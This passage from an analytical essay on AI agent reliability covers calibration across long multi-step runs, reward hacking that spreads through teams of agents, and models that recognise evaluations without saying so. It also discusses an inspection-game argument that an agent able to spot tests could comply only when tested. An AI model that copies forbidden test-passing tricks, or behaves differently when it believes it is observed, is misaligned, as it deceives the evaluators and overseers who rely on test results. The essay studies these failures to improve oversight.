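| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The results range from slightly worse than guessing to modestly better. The Kimi-K2.5 results on telecom mean little because the model failed only about four of the 114 tasks. The first two measures aren't available for most leading closed models, since their developers don't consistently release the probabilities. Estimating uncertainty by repeating a long run many times takes a lot of compute.

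These scores show that averaging over a run works badly, but the probabilities may contain information that the average discards. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on how a model's uncertainty changed as it worked through a problem, including how steeply and evenly it fell. The classifier predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 0.807, and almost as well from the first 300 pieces of text. However, they tested small models on school mathematics and logic puzzles, with no user or tools, and for some models the logic results were close to chance. The classifier also needed examples of right and wrong answers to learn from.

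Uncertainty about the user is a separate difficulty. When Oh and colleagues used the agent's model to estimate how predictable the customer's messages were, the estimates differed markedly from those of the model playing the customer. Another model, instructed to predict the customer, came closer in many cases. Real customers presumably differ from both the simulated customer and the model predicting it.

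### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated run

An agent's calibration at single steps does not determine its chance of completing a long task. Suppose an agent is perfectly calibrated at each step, so that 99% of the steps to which it gives 99% confidence succeed. If failures are independent, its chance of completing 50 such steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61. If all 50 steps succeed or fail together, the chance is 0.99. If no run has more than one failure, it is 0.50.

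Clustered failures made a car's detector more dangerous, but they help when every step of a task must succeed, because more runs then have no failures.

Lin and colleagues use a two-step agent and a fair coin to prove that calibrated confidences for each step don't determine how often the whole run succeeds. One toss decides both steps, and each step succeeds on only one side of the coin, so a confidence of one half is calibrated for each step and the product is one quarter. If both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the run never succeeds.

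The correct calculation multiplies conditional probabilities. Let *p*ₖ be the overall chance that step *k* succeeds, and *q*ₖ its chance of success when all the earlier steps have succeeded. The probability *R* that all *T* steps succeed is exactly *q*₁*q*₂…*q*ₜ, with *t* = *T* in the last factor. Lin and colleagues show that the error from using the *p*ₖ instead is limited:

|*R* − Π *p*ₖ| ≤ Σ |*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ|

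where the sum starts at the second step. If 50 steps at 99% all fail together, every *q*ₖ after the first is 1. The bound is then 49 × 0.01 = 0.49, and the actual error is 0.385.

They add that the result depends on what counts as a successful step, and claim, only partly correctly, that the problem disappears if a step succeeds only when the whole task can still succeed. This definition rules out the second coin example, because the first step no longer counts as a success if it makes the second one fail. But in the first example each step still succeeds half the time, so the product is still one quarter, while the run succeeds half the time. Even with this definition, one has to multiply the conditional probabilities.

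To measure the effect over longer runs, Lin and colleagues used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore. A planning program supplied the length of the remaining plan, and a step counted as correct if it didn't make that plan longer. The agent, based on the small model Qwen3.5-9B, made 512 attempts at 134 games. After 20 steps, multiplying the success rates of the individual steps gave 0.490, but the observed proportion of runs without a wrong step was 0.622. After 50 steps, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274.

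So multiplication made the agent look about half as reliable over 50 steps as it was. The bound held, but by step 50 it had grown to 0.757, too loose to be much use. Errors are linked partly because some games are harder than others. A weaker link remained among repeated attempts at the same game. For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the evidence for this weaker link depended on how strictly Lin and colleagues defined a correct step.

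Those products used measured success rates, which an agent in use doesn't have. Multiplying its stated confidences instead adds another error. If an agent's stated confidence is 95% at each of four steps but its true success rate is 85%, the product is 0.81 when it should be 0.52. Lin and colleagues found that this overconfidence was a larger problem than linked errors in chains of four separate questions. In the one condition where errors were measurably linked, overconfidence at single steps contributed about ten times as much to the error in the product as the link did.

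Asking the agent for the probability that the whole task will succeed didn't solve the problem. In ALFWorld, the Qwen agent's forecasts were 12 percentage points too low on average during the first ten steps and 42 points too high during the last ten. The Llama agent's forecasts were too high from the start and 83 points too high by the end. Successful runs tend to finish early, so a run that is still going at step 45 will probably fail, but the forecasts didn't reflect this. A formula that used only the number of steps taken separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama. The agents' own forecasts scored 0.533 and 0.293, so Llama tended to give higher forecasts to the runs that failed.

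These are small models, and the result doesn't always hold. Lin and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 questions that required looking up several passages. Its forecasts ranked the runs better than the step count did, but they were still overconfident at every step. The runs averaged only 2.7 steps, so the test provides little evidence about how good a leading model's forecasts are on long tasks.

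Lin and colleagues also found that the first wrong step in ALFWorld came early, about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later recovered, meaning that the remaining plan returned to its earlier length. But only 10% of Qwen's runs with a wrong step and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute these failures to the steps the agents used for repairs. That is plausible, but harder games could also cause both the early mistake and the final failure.

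Even a calibrated forecast isn't enough to decide when a person should step in. Suppose a check costs $2 and would prevent a mistake that has a 20% chance of happening. If the mistake is opening the wrong file and would cost $5, the check saves $1 on average, which is less than it costs. If the mistake is sending a confidential email to the wrong person and would cost $100, the check saves $20 on average. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the benefit of intervening as well as the risk of failure. This again is standard decision theory, though the estimates are hard to get for an agent working in an office's files.

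### Failures that spread between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent's failure can cause another's. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and the only way to pass was a trick that the instructions forbade. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

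If these figures are taken at face value, a team of four agents that each cheat independently with probability 7% would all cheat about once in 42,000 cases. But if the other three see any first cheat marked as accepted, and each then copies it with probability 94%, all four would cheat about 21% of the time. A safety estimate based on testing each agent alone would not account for this copying.

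Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. The planted agent had only six neighbours, so some of the early cheating must have started elsewhere, and the gap between 44% and 2% doesn't measure copying alone. The team experiments are better evidence of copying because Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

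The spread of cheating also depended on the experimental conditions. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% instead of 30%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for other teams of agents.

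The evidence from real use is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which bad behaviour seems to have spread among a group of agents through a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were looking for ways to cheat, so those that read it may already have been more inclined to do so.

Probability theory can model failures that spread between agents by making each agent's chance of failing depend on what its neighbours have done. Epidemiologists have used such models since the 1920s. Roughly, a failure spreads if each failing agent causes more than one other to fail, and dies out if it causes fewer than one. The small-gain condition limits errors in a feedback loop in much the same way. The theory already exists, but measuring how fast failures spread requires testing the whole team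 on tasks like those it will do.

### Tests that a model can recognise

One weakness of such tests is that a model may recognise them. OpenAI reports that this ability grows with each generation of its models (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026). Stronger models are better at noticing inconsistent tool results, made-up data or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a certain response, so a once-realistic test may look artificial to newer models.

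The model's output may also leave out what it has detected. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude model from early 2026 identified most evaluations but disclosed this in only a small share of interactions. The institute's own report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes a wider decline in several properties that let people monitor AI systems.

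Recognising a test matters if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model breaks a rule 1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 2.8%. If it wrongly suspects a test 10% of the time in real use, its failure rate there will be 9.1%. Running more tests would only give a more precise estimate of the 2.8%.

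Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae describes a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared six models' results on a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar cases of real use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. Results depended most on which ability a model's reasoning identified as the one being tested. The success rate was 61% when the reasoning identified it correctly, but only 23% when it mistook the test for one of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because the warning then looked like an instruction to ignore. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, but the result is a good reason not to assume that models always behave better under test.

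This is a distribution shift that breaks exchangeability, as a change in the weather does, but here testing itself helps cause the shift. Running more tests won't help if the tester can't make them look like real use.

### Does game theory already cover this?

Hand-written software has detected tests too. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and switch on their full pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software used no machine learning, and engineers didn't need a new theory to understand it.

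Game theory has studied such problems for decades, including as inspection games in which one side may break a rule and the other decides when to check. Suppose an agent gains 1 by breaking a rule in real use and loses 9 if it does so in a test, and a share *s* of all situations are tests. If it can't tell the two apart, breaking the rule brings an average gain of

(1 − *s*) × 1 − *s* × 9 = 1 − 10*s*

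so it pays to obey once tests make up more than 10% of situations. If the agent can always recognise a test, it can obey then and break the rule at all other times, however many tests there are. The practical lesson is to make some tests indistinguishable from real use. OpenAI's efforts to make its tests more realistic follow the same logic.

But nobody can state a language model's gains and losses with any confidence. The warnings study suggests that the inspection game can even predict the wrong direction, since the models did worse in the test without any apparent motive. In the 1960s John Harsanyi showed how to include players whose aims and information are unknown, by giving probabilities to the types a player might be. One type could be a model that misreads the purpose of a test. Somebody would still have to think of that type and justify its probability, which raises the problems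 of missing events and Knightian uncertainty again.

A game may also have several stable outcomes. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can both keep left or both keep right, and their wish to avoid a crash doesn't determine which they will do. Teams of agents could likewise settle into different habits, and we might not be able to predict which ones even if we knew their aims completely.

Engineers can avoid some of these questions by limiting what an agent can do. Lin and colleagues discuss shields, which work like the safety filters of robust control but can enforce written rules. A rule that no agent may delete a customer database without a person's approval works the same way whether the agent has recognised a test, copied a teammate or misunderstood its task. Shields protect only against harms that somebody can specify in advance, which rarely include confident wrong answers.
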